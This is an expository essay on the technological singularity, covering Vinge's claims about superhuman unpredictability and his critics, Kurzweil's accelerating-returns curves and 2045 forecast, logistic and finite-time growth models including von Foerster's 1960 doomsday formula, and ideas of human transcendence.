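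Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. *Technological singularity*, the slightly revised version of his paper, contains his best guess, which he based on computer networks. Strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought many people who speculated about superintelligence had only the weak kind in mind, and that considering the strong kind was a better way to guess what would follow.

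The two kinds also differ in how far they would defeat prediction. A patient person with a recording and enough time could in principle follow everything a fast human-level mind did. In practice, people would fall behind because they would have less time to think. Only a mind of the strong kind could be impossible for people to predict even in principle.

### Ordinary research as a way there

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was probably an easier way to reach superhumanity than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. The projects he proposed for it were modest, and he noted that a computer science department of 1993 could do research on all of them. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and programs, and decision aids to take guidance from the user as well as give it. Local networks could make a group more effective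 than its members, and better interfaces could free people from sitting in front of a computer. He believed that the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity, in his sense, first. He cited USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups, as evidence of the Internet's power. He thought the groups' collective advice was all that kept computer systems of the time from breaking under their own complexity.

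Yet Vinge described the result as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is a tension in the paper but not a contradiction, because small causes can have large effects. Vinge compared the process to an avalanche and imagined startled researchers protesting that they had only been adjusting parameters. But a small change sets off an avalanche only when the conditions are already in place, and nothing in his list shows that better interfaces and networks would bring people to comparable conditions. People now carry networked computers everywhere, as he had hoped, but this has not by itself made anyone superhuman.

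On the email list, Damien Sullivan raised a further difficulty with the network route. He wrote that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions that depend on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, language, money, writing and law had already brought about the singularity. Vinge recalled meeting the idea in 1982, when someone in the audience at an AI conference thought this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

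If companies count as superhuman, then superhumanity can arrive without making the future unintelligible, so Vinge's essential condition does not produce the effect he attributed to it. If they do not count, he has to explain what a network must have that a company lacks. His description of strong superhumanity suggests that the members would have to share thoughts so closely that they stopped being separate people, and none of the modest projects does that.

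### Whether a smarter mind is unpredictable

Vinge put the limit most strongly in a 1995 interview with Wired, in a passage preserved in Elon University's collection of predictions about the Internet. He said things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and that he chose the word "singularity" for that reason. The argument is that after the turning point, minds smarter than ours will make the decisions that shape the world, and we cannot foresee those decisions because we would have to be as smart as the minds making them. Anyone who could work out a smarter mind's ideas in advance could have had those ideas unaided.

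Chess supports only part of the second premise. In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player could not have predicted all its moves, because anyone who could would have been able to play them against Kasparov and would have been as strong as the machine. But a weak player facing Deep Blue can predict with near certainty that the machine will win, and the stronger the machine, the safer the prediction. A person can therefore predict the outcome a smarter mind will reach without knowing the moves it will make.

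The weak player can do this because he knows what Deep Blue is trying to achieve and which rules it has to obey. Physics supplies some of the rules for the world at large. For example, Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who commented on Vinge in 1998, noted that even a superhuman mind very probably cannot send signals faster than light. He also pointed out that a prediction is useful, even if uncertain, when it identifies some futures as more probable than others. That is enough to refute the claim that the future is "completely unknowable". But Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics, economics or society after such a change, the subjects people most want forecasts about.

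Nick Bostrom separated unpredictability from the other claims people made under the word "singularity". He argued that anyone who knows a superintelligence's values can predict the broad result of creating it, because its power will let it make the world conform to those values. Its creators can influence those values, and he saw no reason why a mind should revolt against its deepest aims merely because it had become intelligent enough. He also pointed out that if, as Vinge claimed, we can't know what the world will be like after the turning point, nobody has a reason to bring about the turning point in one way rather than another.

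Bostrom's objection is the most damaging to the strong claim, because it explains how we could predict the behaviour of minds of any intelligence. The objection depends on the creators giving a mind the values they intended, and he allowed that a serious mistake might prevent this. He also conceded that knowing a mind's values would not always let us recognise the outcome it wanted. We can recognise a won game of chess, but if a superintelligence wanted the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, we might know its goal perfectly and still not know which arrangement of matter it would choose.

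Hanson attacked the comparison behind Vinge's premise, which likened people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. He replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and a developed science of minds. He added that people can work in groups, which already understand things that no single member does. He saw no reason why the ideas behind a more capable mind could not be explained to us. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this.

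Vinge could have replied that understanding an explanation is much easier than working something out without one. A student can follow a proof that surprises her and that she would never have found herself. Hanson gives good reasons to think that people could make sense of a superhuman world once they were in it and had someone to explain it. But Vinge's wall is a limit on predicting that world beforehand, when nobody can explain it.

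Finney turned the analogy around, arguing that even insects predict people fairly well. A butterfly's instincts contain a simple model of the world in which a large moving animal is a possible threat, and that model works on humans. Cockroaches and lice thrive among us without understanding anything about us. We might similarly predict a few simple things about posthuman minds while missing most of their thoughts. This is true, but it offers little comfort, because those predictions could leave out whatever decides our future. The butterfly's model helps it dodge a net but doesn't include the farmer who will plough up the meadow next spring, which matters far more to the butterfly's future.

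### What Vinge conceded in 1998

Vinge's replies to these critics were milder than his earlier statements. He reduced his idea to two points and called it "a limited notion". He argued that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He denied that anything would become infinite, and thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested something would.

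He had wanted the word to convey the idea of a prediction horizon. He had borrowed the term from general relativity, where in his account it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". This is very different from the interview with Wired. If a more complicated description exists, someone can describe what lies beyond the horizon, even if our current models cannot.

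Vinge was surprised that his critics concentrated on unknowability, since people had usually doubted that machines could reach the human level. He said his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view of superhumanity" increasingly plausible. Only a small part of what happens in a human mind is conscious, and he suggested that superhuman minds might be similar. The unconscious part would coordinate vast amounts of information, while the self-aware part that made the decisions might be no deeper than a person. Such a being would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. We could perhaps understand its aims and reasons, as we can with Deep Blue, but we would have no access to the process that produced its hunches.

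His practical advice also fits the milder view better. He wrote that if the transition were slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if such thinking has some chance of being right.

Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found little to object to in "less understandable". He thought the remaining dispute was over how soon superhuman minds would appear and how fast they would change the world. When Vinge then treated several different scenarios as versions of the same idea, Hanson complained on the list that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because Vinge had made his claim about prediction easier to defend by making it much weaker.

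### A horizon that depends on who is looking

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "concept horizon", because a horizon is always relative to an observer. Different people would reach it at different points, and its position would keep shifting. He thought that most people had already reached it, because the future mix of people and machines looks confusing to them however fast it comes. Michael Lorrey went further, arguing on the email list that anyone who becomes more intelligent can also see further ahead, so the singularity always lies in the future and nobody ever reaches it.

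A person who becomes superhuman through a long series of intelligence amplifications might understand every step, and then there would be no point at which the old models failed for that person. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, too large for the ordinary flexibility of the human mind. Second, "horizon" implies that the person who arrives is the same one who set out. An embryo grows into a child by continuous steps, but he did not think that anyone would describe this as an embryo seeing further. If identity does not survive the change, the being who understands the outcome is someone other than the person who could not predict it.

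Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examined the observer's position more systematically by comparing "outsiders", unaccelerated humans, with "insiders", software minds running on ever better computers. In one scenario, the insiders convert a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient machines. At first, the outsiders can record what happens and study it in slow motion, with a growing lag, but later their recording equipment cannot keep up. Even a perfect record might not help, because efficient minds would compress their data, and fully compressed data look like random noise. Hutter doubted that the outsiders would still associate what they saw with intelligence. In a second scenario, the insiders spread outward, turning more and more matter into computers, and the outsiders lose the competition for resources.

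The insiders may notice just as little. If the extra computing power speeds up their minds and their virtual surroundings by the same factor, the only change they see is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the power goes into adding individuals instead, no single mind becomes more intelligent. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither group experiences one.

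He described these scenarios as caricatures, and the paradox depends on their simplicity. In a society where some minds improved faster than others, the slower ones would notice. Outsiders would also notice factories turning the landscape into computers, whatever they thought was going on inside. The physical change would be real for all observers, though they might understand it differently.

Hutter's treatment of speed makes Vinge's idea of weak superhumanity more precise. He used a measure that rates an agent from 0 to 1 by how well it would achieve goals across all possible environments. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make the best possible decision in any situation if it had unlimited computing power. Real machines could come ever closer to that score but never reach it. If people are already near it, later minds would differ from us mainly in speed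 and information, and outsiders could record their world and play it back slowly to understand what was happening, for as long as their equipment allowed. Hutter doubted that we are so near the limit but said he could not rule it out.

Hutter also showed that the choice of scale can easily make improvement look like an explosion. On a scale where perfect chess play scores 1, three programs might score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, each only slightly better than the one before. On the scale 1/(1 − score), the same programs get 10, 100 and 1,000, and the figure goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. He thought the first scale more plausible for chess, where nothing dramatic has happened. In a close contest, however, a tiny advantage can decide who wins everything, so small gains on a bounded scale can still have large consequences.

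The prediction horizon is real even though it depends on the observer. The horizon at sea also depends on where the ship is, and the sailors still cannot see past it. People who have to make plans now have ordinary human minds, so it does not help them that a better mind will find what lies beyond the horizon obvious.

### How far Vinge's future departs from computing

Vinge claimed a break in the pace of progress, but not in the methods that would produce the first superhuman minds. Three of his routes to such minds continue the hardware trend, and he assigned many of the preparatory projects to existing university departments. The exceptions are biological, such as the experiments on animal embryos. He expected progress to accelerate in an "exponential runaway" that might take place "in the blink of an eye". He supported this by comparing it with evolution, which makes a speed-up plausible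 but gives no rate. Hanson's examples show that faster processors do not automatically bring faster progress.

Vinge at first described the singularity as a complete break in foreseeability, after which we could not predict even the broad outline of the future. By 1998 he was defending only the weaker claim that this future would be harder to understand than earlier ones. His own paper had already outlined several possibilities, including human extinction, a world in which near-human minds survive as components of greater ones, and a golden age in which people become their own successors.

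Vinge's concessions about prediction during the debate did not weaken his claim that the singularity would be a break in kind. He made superhuman minds the essence of the event, so life after it would no longer be human life with better tools, even if it were completely predictable. Intelligence amplification makes it difficult to say when the break occurs, because a person who improves step by step may never notice that they are no longer human in the present sense. Vinge thought that such a being would contain everything the original person had been "but vastly more", and he wondered what fellow feeling it could have for the person it once was.

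## Growth curves: Kurzweil's exponential and curves that reach infinity

Ray Kurzweil's account of the singularity looks more like an extension of computing than any other. Vinge used the hardware trend to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive, but by "singularity" he meant their arrival, whereas Kurzweil means a late stage of the trend itself. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its effects so deep, that human life changes irreversibly.

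Kurzweil wrote that, mathematically, the curve has "no discontinuity, no rupture" and growth rates stay finite, although people who have not enhanced their minds will see an abrupt break. Yet he illustrated the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which goes to infinity as x approaches zero, so readers can easily take him to be predicting infinite progress. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his law of accelerating returns, introduces the singularity as the point where a function breaks down and takes that function to be the rate of progress. An exponential curve has no such point, but another family of curves does.

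### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolutionary processes speed up through feedback, because they use the methods developed at one stage to create the next. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the animal body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

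Kurzweil described the feedback in computing with two equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, or W′ = cW, where W′ is the rate of change of W and c is a constant. This growth is exponential, and its doubling time stays the same because knowledge grows twice as fast when there is twice as much of it.

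No single technology can improve like this forever. In Kurzweil's account, each one follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off as it nears its limits, and a new technology takes over. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers, and found that progress had continued through five technologies: electromechanical machines like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

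The law depends most on this part, because without it growth would level off with the current technology. The evidence is four successful handovers from one technology to the next. Each time, a replacement was available and engineers had good reasons to look for one, but the next handover could still fail or come late.

Kurzweil then added a second level of exponential growth. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. In the 1940s the industry was a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year. If spending N also grows exponentially, the equation becomes W′ = cNW, and the doubling time shrinks. In his data, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

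The result is a double exponential, an exponential curve whose exponent also grows exponentially. Kurzweil's algebra ends in an exponent that grows with the square of time, but solving his equation gives a true double exponential, the form he also fitted to the machines. His fitted formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The doubling time it implies falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about four months in 2100, but it never reaches zero.

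### How he got to 2045

In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but called that only a precursor to the singularity.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation. He put the capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's new computers would therefore match all living brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and one year's new computers would have a billion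 times the capacity of all living brains.

The last step takes about thirty doublings. Kurzweil's dates allow roughly fifteen years for them, or one every six months. At one doubling a year, the step would end in the early 2060s. So the date depends heavily on the second level of growth, which is the law's most demanding assumption about the future.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity should come when machines exceed all human brains a billionfold, rather than when they match them in the early 2030s. Kurzweil's argument also never compares the pace of software with that of hardware, although he agrees that machines need both. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* adds that transistors have been shrinking more slowly in recent years and that progress depends on a reasonably stable society. But it also notes that a single breakthrough can bring much wider progress than anyone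 expected, as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) did around 2012. These points make Kurzweil's date less certain but do not show that it is too early.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He repeated that he meant the word as a metaphor and did not expect infinite rates of change. But he gave trained neural networks much more credit for progress in AI than he had in 2005, when he relied mainly on reverse-engineering the brain. He also called the singularity an event, in which people expand their minds by connecting their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud. In 2005 he had defined it as a period of rapid change that would result in a merger of brain and machine.

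### Why an exponential has no special point

A quantity that doubles every two years, like the transistor count under Moore's law, grows 32-fold in any ten years, whether from 1970 to 1980 or from 2040 to 2050. If X(t) = 2^(t/2), then X(t + 10) = 32 × X(t) for every t. Plotted in units 32 times as large, each decade of the curve looks exactly like the one before, so the curve's shape doesn't distinguish any decade from the others.

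Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which growth becomes explosive. But where the knee appears depends on where the graph ends. If a quantity doubles every two years, its value ten years before the end is always about 3% of its final value, and twenty years before the end it is about 0.1%, so the graph looks flat until its last decade or so and then rises steeply.

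Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, built *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, around this point. He imagined Benjamin Franklin plotting progress in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen. Kelly also reproduced graphs by Philip Winston. The first shows a vertical rise thirty years ahead. When Winston extends the same curve by another ten years, the earlier rise looks almost flat and a new vertical rise appears at the end. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

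In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole rather than a point of infinity. But he argued that equal doublings can have very unequal consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes (connected computers) in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million nodes, also in three doublings, and the effects were far more widespread.

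This is a good answer to the charge that the singularity is meaningless, but it changes where the date comes from. We can use a curve to predict when a quantity will reach some level, but we need separate evidence that something important happens at that level. In Kurzweil's own parable, for example, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. The day the pads fill the lake is special only because of the size of the lake, and the pads also have to stop spreading that day.

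Part of Kelly's argument doesn't apply to a double exponential, because its doubling time gets shorter. One could therefore date the singularity to when doublings become too quick for people to follow. Under Kurzweil's 2001 formula, computing power per dollar would still take about eight months to double in 2045, and the doubling time would not fall to a day until almost 2500. He expected machines to take over the research well before then. If that takeover is what makes progress too fast to follow, his prediction depends more on Good's feedback loop than on the price of computing.

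Kelly also objected to the book's "Countdown to Singularity" chart. It plots the time since each major event, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time to the next event, with both axes logarithmic. The events fall close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, which seemed to put the singularity at that moment. Kurzweil called the extension invalid because the time axis is logarithmic.

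He was right about that, but the same feature weakens the chart as evidence. Suppose events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Each gap is half the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points fall on a straight line, and the events cluster near whatever date the person drawing the chart calls the present. A historian who knows recent events in more detail than distant ones would produce this pattern in any century. Anders Sandberg warned of this bias in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, since we have more data about recent times and nearby events may seem more dramatic.

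### Curves that level off

Growth that meets a limit often follows a logistic curve, given by X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the growing quantity and K is its ceiling. While X is small, K − X hardly changes and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half the ceiling, then slows. Kurzweil accepts such a curve for each technology, while the physicist Theodore Modis applies one to the whole history of technological change.

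In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argued that every exponential in a real growth process is part of some logistic curve, and that the knee of Kurzweil's curve can be at most about 13% of the way to the logistic's ceiling. At that point, an exponential that started out together with the logistic is 15% above it, so the two are easy to tell apart from there on. A quantity at 13% of its ceiling can grow by a factor of less than eight before reaching it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis put the growth remaining after the knee at about one order of magnitude, whereas Kurzweil's singularity requires many.

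This argument is weak because it relies on the knee. Kelly showed that the knee's position depends on where the graph ends, so we cannot use it to judge how far away the ceiling is. A process at 1% of its ceiling looks much the same as one at a millionth of it. Kurzweil agrees that there is a ceiling, set by how much computation matter and energy can support, but he expects no one to come near it this century. He and Modis therefore disagree about the ceiling's height, which we cannot work out from the early part of a logistic curve.

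Modis has better evidence in his list of historical milestones. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) describes how he combined thirteen sources into 28 major events and gave each a complexity value, which was larger the sooner the next event followed. Kurzweil used the same milestones to argue that change is accelerating. Modis fitted a logistic curve to the running total of the values and found that the total had reached 50.1% of its ceiling in 1990. On this reading, change was fastest around then and was about to slow down.

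Modis later checked his forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He reported that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. On the logistic curve, the next one was due in about 2033. This check tests the two curves against each other, since their predictions differ, but Modis both made the forecasts and judged them. Someone who counted the advances in deep learning around 2012 as a milestone would have scored them differently. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) extends the series from fire to artificial intelligence and cautiously concludes that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow.

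The Extropians, a movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, defined the singularity as the inflection point of this curve, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Sandberg cites their list of frequently asked questions, along with Modis, for this meaning. It is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's, since it makes the singularity the end of acceleration. One advantage over the plain exponential is that a logistic curve has an inflection point regardless of where the graph ends. Under this definition, the singularity may already have happened. Sandberg mentions D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit a logistic curve to progress in physics, which placed the midpoint in 1925.

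In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress towards human-level AI in particular might slow. Kurzweil's law, they wrote, describes past trends and is not a physical law. Faster hardware would not be enough, because the software for a human-level mind would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards this understanding, because the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In their view, a wiring diagram of the brain would not solve this problem, just as a diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough for a programmer to simulate its flight.

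Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a gas is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. His example was a planning problem for which, between 1988 and 2003, faster processors brought a speedup of about 1,000 times and better algorithms a further 43,000 times. He argued that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself, because the design has to fit into the genome and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil had estimated that the genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes once the redundant parts are compressed.

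The algorithm example shows that software can improve quickly, but it concerns one well-defined problem. The argument from the genome is weaker, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. The success of trained neural networks has damaged Allen's case more. Their builders often cannot explain what the networks have learned, so a detailed theory of human thought was not necessary for much of the progress since 2011. The brake could still act by making each advance require more research effort, as in Thorstad's figures for drugs and semiconductors.

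### Curves that reach infinity

The equation X′ = gX^φ describes both exponential growth and the curves that reach infinity. X is a quantity such as knowledge or output, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly X's growth depends on its current size. If φ is 1, growth is proportional to X and the curve is exponential. If φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and X reaches infinity.

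In the table, X starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year in every row.

| φ | X after 25 years | X after 49 years | When X becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.22 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.66 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.81 | after 500 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | 50.0 | after 50 years |

For the first half-century, a person with imperfect data could hardly tell the second row from the third, although only one of them stays finite forever. The last row also looks unremarkable after 25 years.

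The simplest case with φ = 2 is X = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T. This is called a finite-time singularity. X is 1/8 eight years before T, 1/4 four years before and 1/2 two years before. Each doubling takes half as long as the last (four years, then two, then one, and so on), and all of them together take eight years. The curve is smooth at every date before T, and no new cause appears as T approaches.

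Kurzweil's figures can look like a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. He wrote that progress equivalent to twenty years at the rate of 2000 would take fourteen years, and that the next twenty years' worth would take seven. In his critique *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess assumed that the steps would keep shortening in the same way and called the result absurd. If each step did take half as long as the last, the steps would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's stated assumption is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The steps then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and their total has no limit. Bess's reading is understandable, since two numbers are not enough to distinguish an exponential from a curve that reaches infinity.

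Changing one assumption in the law would also produce a finite-time singularity. Sandberg noted that Kurzweil lets spending on computing grow at a steady exponential rate, unaffected by the knowledge that computing produces. If better technology made the economy grow faster, and the economy then spent more on technology, the equations would behave like those with φ above 1. Kurzweil discussed the issue with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose models often went to infinity. He thought it hard to justify a value of φ above 1, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because he found infinite information so unlikely.

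The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the opposite choice in a 1985 model of AI research. Once machines have roughly human ability, money buys more artificial researchers, and the larger research community makes computing power per dollar double faster. In Sandberg's version of the model, the community becomes infinite in less than five years at one level of spending, and in about 21 years at a hundredth of that level. When research capacity feeds its own growth, the time to reach infinity can therefore be surprisingly insensitive to funding, as long as nothing else runs short.

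### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The most famous finite-time singularity concerns human population rather than machines. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They collected about two dozen estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for a curve that fitted them all.

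They reasoned that most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population makes a stronger player. Population growth per person should then increase with the number of people. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

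where N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the growth equation, this corresponds to φ = 2.01. The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, and 0.87 of a year is about 317 days, which gives 13 November. The fit left an uncertainty of about five and a half years either way. The exact day was partly a joke, since it was a Friday the thirteenth and von Foerster's birthday. The authors added that people would be squeezed to death before they could starve.

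In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years remained until the formula's date of 2026.87. Raising 66.37 to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives 2.81 billion people. The United Nations now estimates that the population was 3.02 billion, so the formula was about 7% too low. The table extends the comparison, using United Nations estimates and, for 2026, its projection.

| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
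|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 |

For thirty years after the paper appeared, there were more people than its formula predicted. The growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and then fell as families had fewer children, though this was not yet visible in the total. Sandberg therefore dates the failure of curves like this one to about 1970. By 2000 the formula required growth of almost 4% a year, while actual growth was about 1.3%. For the middle of 2026, it gives a population almost 58 times too large.

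The paper also estimates that Charlemagne, using the same method, would have come within 300 years of the date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, a repost of an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, makes a similar claim about economic data, that a Roman, a medieval Burgundian and a Victorian would all have predicted infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. On a curve like von Foerster's, then, Franklin would have forecast roughly the same date as we do. This is the clearest difference from Kelly's mirage, in which an observer on an exponential curve always sees the steep part just ahead, so Franklin would have put the singularity in 1800. But Alexander goes too far when he says that Kurzweil expected the economy to reach infinity.

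The economist Michael Kremer later gave this kind of growth a firmer economic basis. In his 1993 model, people have just enough food to live on, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. A larger population contains more inventors, and each invention builds on existing technology, so technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the population. When population keeps pace with technology, its own percentage growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is φ = 2 again. Kremer found that population growth was roughly proportional to population for most of history. The model also suggests why this pattern ended. The pattern depends on people using extra output to raise more children, and once richer families chose to have fewer, a larger output no longer produced a proportionally larger population.

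### One law, with continuity and breakdown

If von Foerster's formula had been true, the same law would have governed population in the year 1000, in 1900 and on 12 November 2026, but it has no value for 13 November. People often argue about whether the singularity continues existing trends or breaks with them, and this one unchanged law implies both.

But a population cannot be infinite, so the formula had to fail before its final date. Sandberg draws the same lesson from gravity, where an infinite value, such as the density at the centre of a black hole, marks the limit of a theory that still works elsewhere. He rejects the argument that growth models with φ above 1 must be wrong because they end in infinity, since a model can describe the past and near future well without holding forever. The infinity means that some factor missing from the model will become important before the date arrives,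 but it does not show which factor or what will follow. Population growth slowed, though a collapse or a new source of growth would also have removed the infinity.

Sandberg describes a model of city growth that shows how this could work with Kurzweil's succession of technologies. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so their growth heads towards a finite-time singularity. Resources run short before then, and the city faces collapse unless some innovation raises the limit and starts a new cycle. Each cycle begins with a larger city and is therefore shorter than the last. The innovations have to come faster and faster, and the series of cycles approaches a singularity of its own. Kurzweil's law also needs a new technology whenever an old one levels off. If the intervals between technologies have to keep shrinking, people or machines must find replacements ever faster.

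It is hard to tell from historical data which kind of curve we are on. A long run of growth can look like one hyperbola or like a few exponential eras in succession. In Hanson's study of economic history, the exponential eras fitted the data better. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed more direct tests, based on whether the economy shows the changes that should precede an economic singularity.

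### What the curves imply about the four breaks

Kurzweil's law includes changes of method in the trend. Established computing has already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, and on his account three-dimensional circuits would be another step of the same kind. He treats machines that design their successors as a stronger version of the feedback that began when engineers first used computers to design computers. This describes the technique fairly but plays down the change from human to machine designers. Von Foerster's and Kremer's models are about population and do not address methods of computing.

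None of the accelerating curves contains a break in pace, meaning a departure from the earlier curve. The plain exponential has a constant doubling time, and the double exponential and the hyperbola each speed up by a fixed rule. Modis and Allen predict a break in the form of a slowdown, and population growth had one after 1970. Anyone who expects the curve to reach infinity also expects a break at the end, because something has to replace the growth rule by then.

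Kurzweil said he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the singularity, so he claims a smaller break in what we can foresee than Vinge did in his stronger statements. Like Moore's law, his curves forecast the price and power of computing, not how people will live. The curves that reach infinity predict nothing beyond a certain date, but this is a limit of their equations, since demographers using other models could forecast the population of 2027.

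Kurzweil claims a qualitative break, because he expects people to merge with their machines and transcend biology, though he insists that the result will still be human. No growth curve can establish this claim, because the price of computing could fall on schedule until 2045 while people went on using computers as separate tools.

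## From smarter machines to human transcendence

Kurzweil gave *The Singularity Is Near* the subtitle *When Humans Transcend Biology*. Good and Vinge had argued mainly about what superhuman minds could do, but the subtitle is about what humans will become. Transcendence, the claim that humans will pass into a different and higher form of existence, is older than the computer. An argument for superintelligence needs several further premises to support that claim.

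### From the Omega Point to uploaded minds

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, based his account of human destiny on evolution. His book *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared in 1955, after his death, because the Church had not let him publish it. He argued that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. Matter had given rise to life and life to thought, and human thought was now forming a layer around the planet. He expected this layer to converge on a single centre, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. He believed people would become more fully themselves in this union.

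Teilhard already believed that evolution had a direction and expected human minds to join in something greater. He thought a divine centre drew evolution forward, and his account did not require a machine more intelligent than a person. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler kept the name Omega Point but argued that immensely powerful computers in the far future could bring back everyone who has ever lived by simulating them. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines such claims in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, and quotes Tipler's description of the soul as a program "being run on a computer called the brain".

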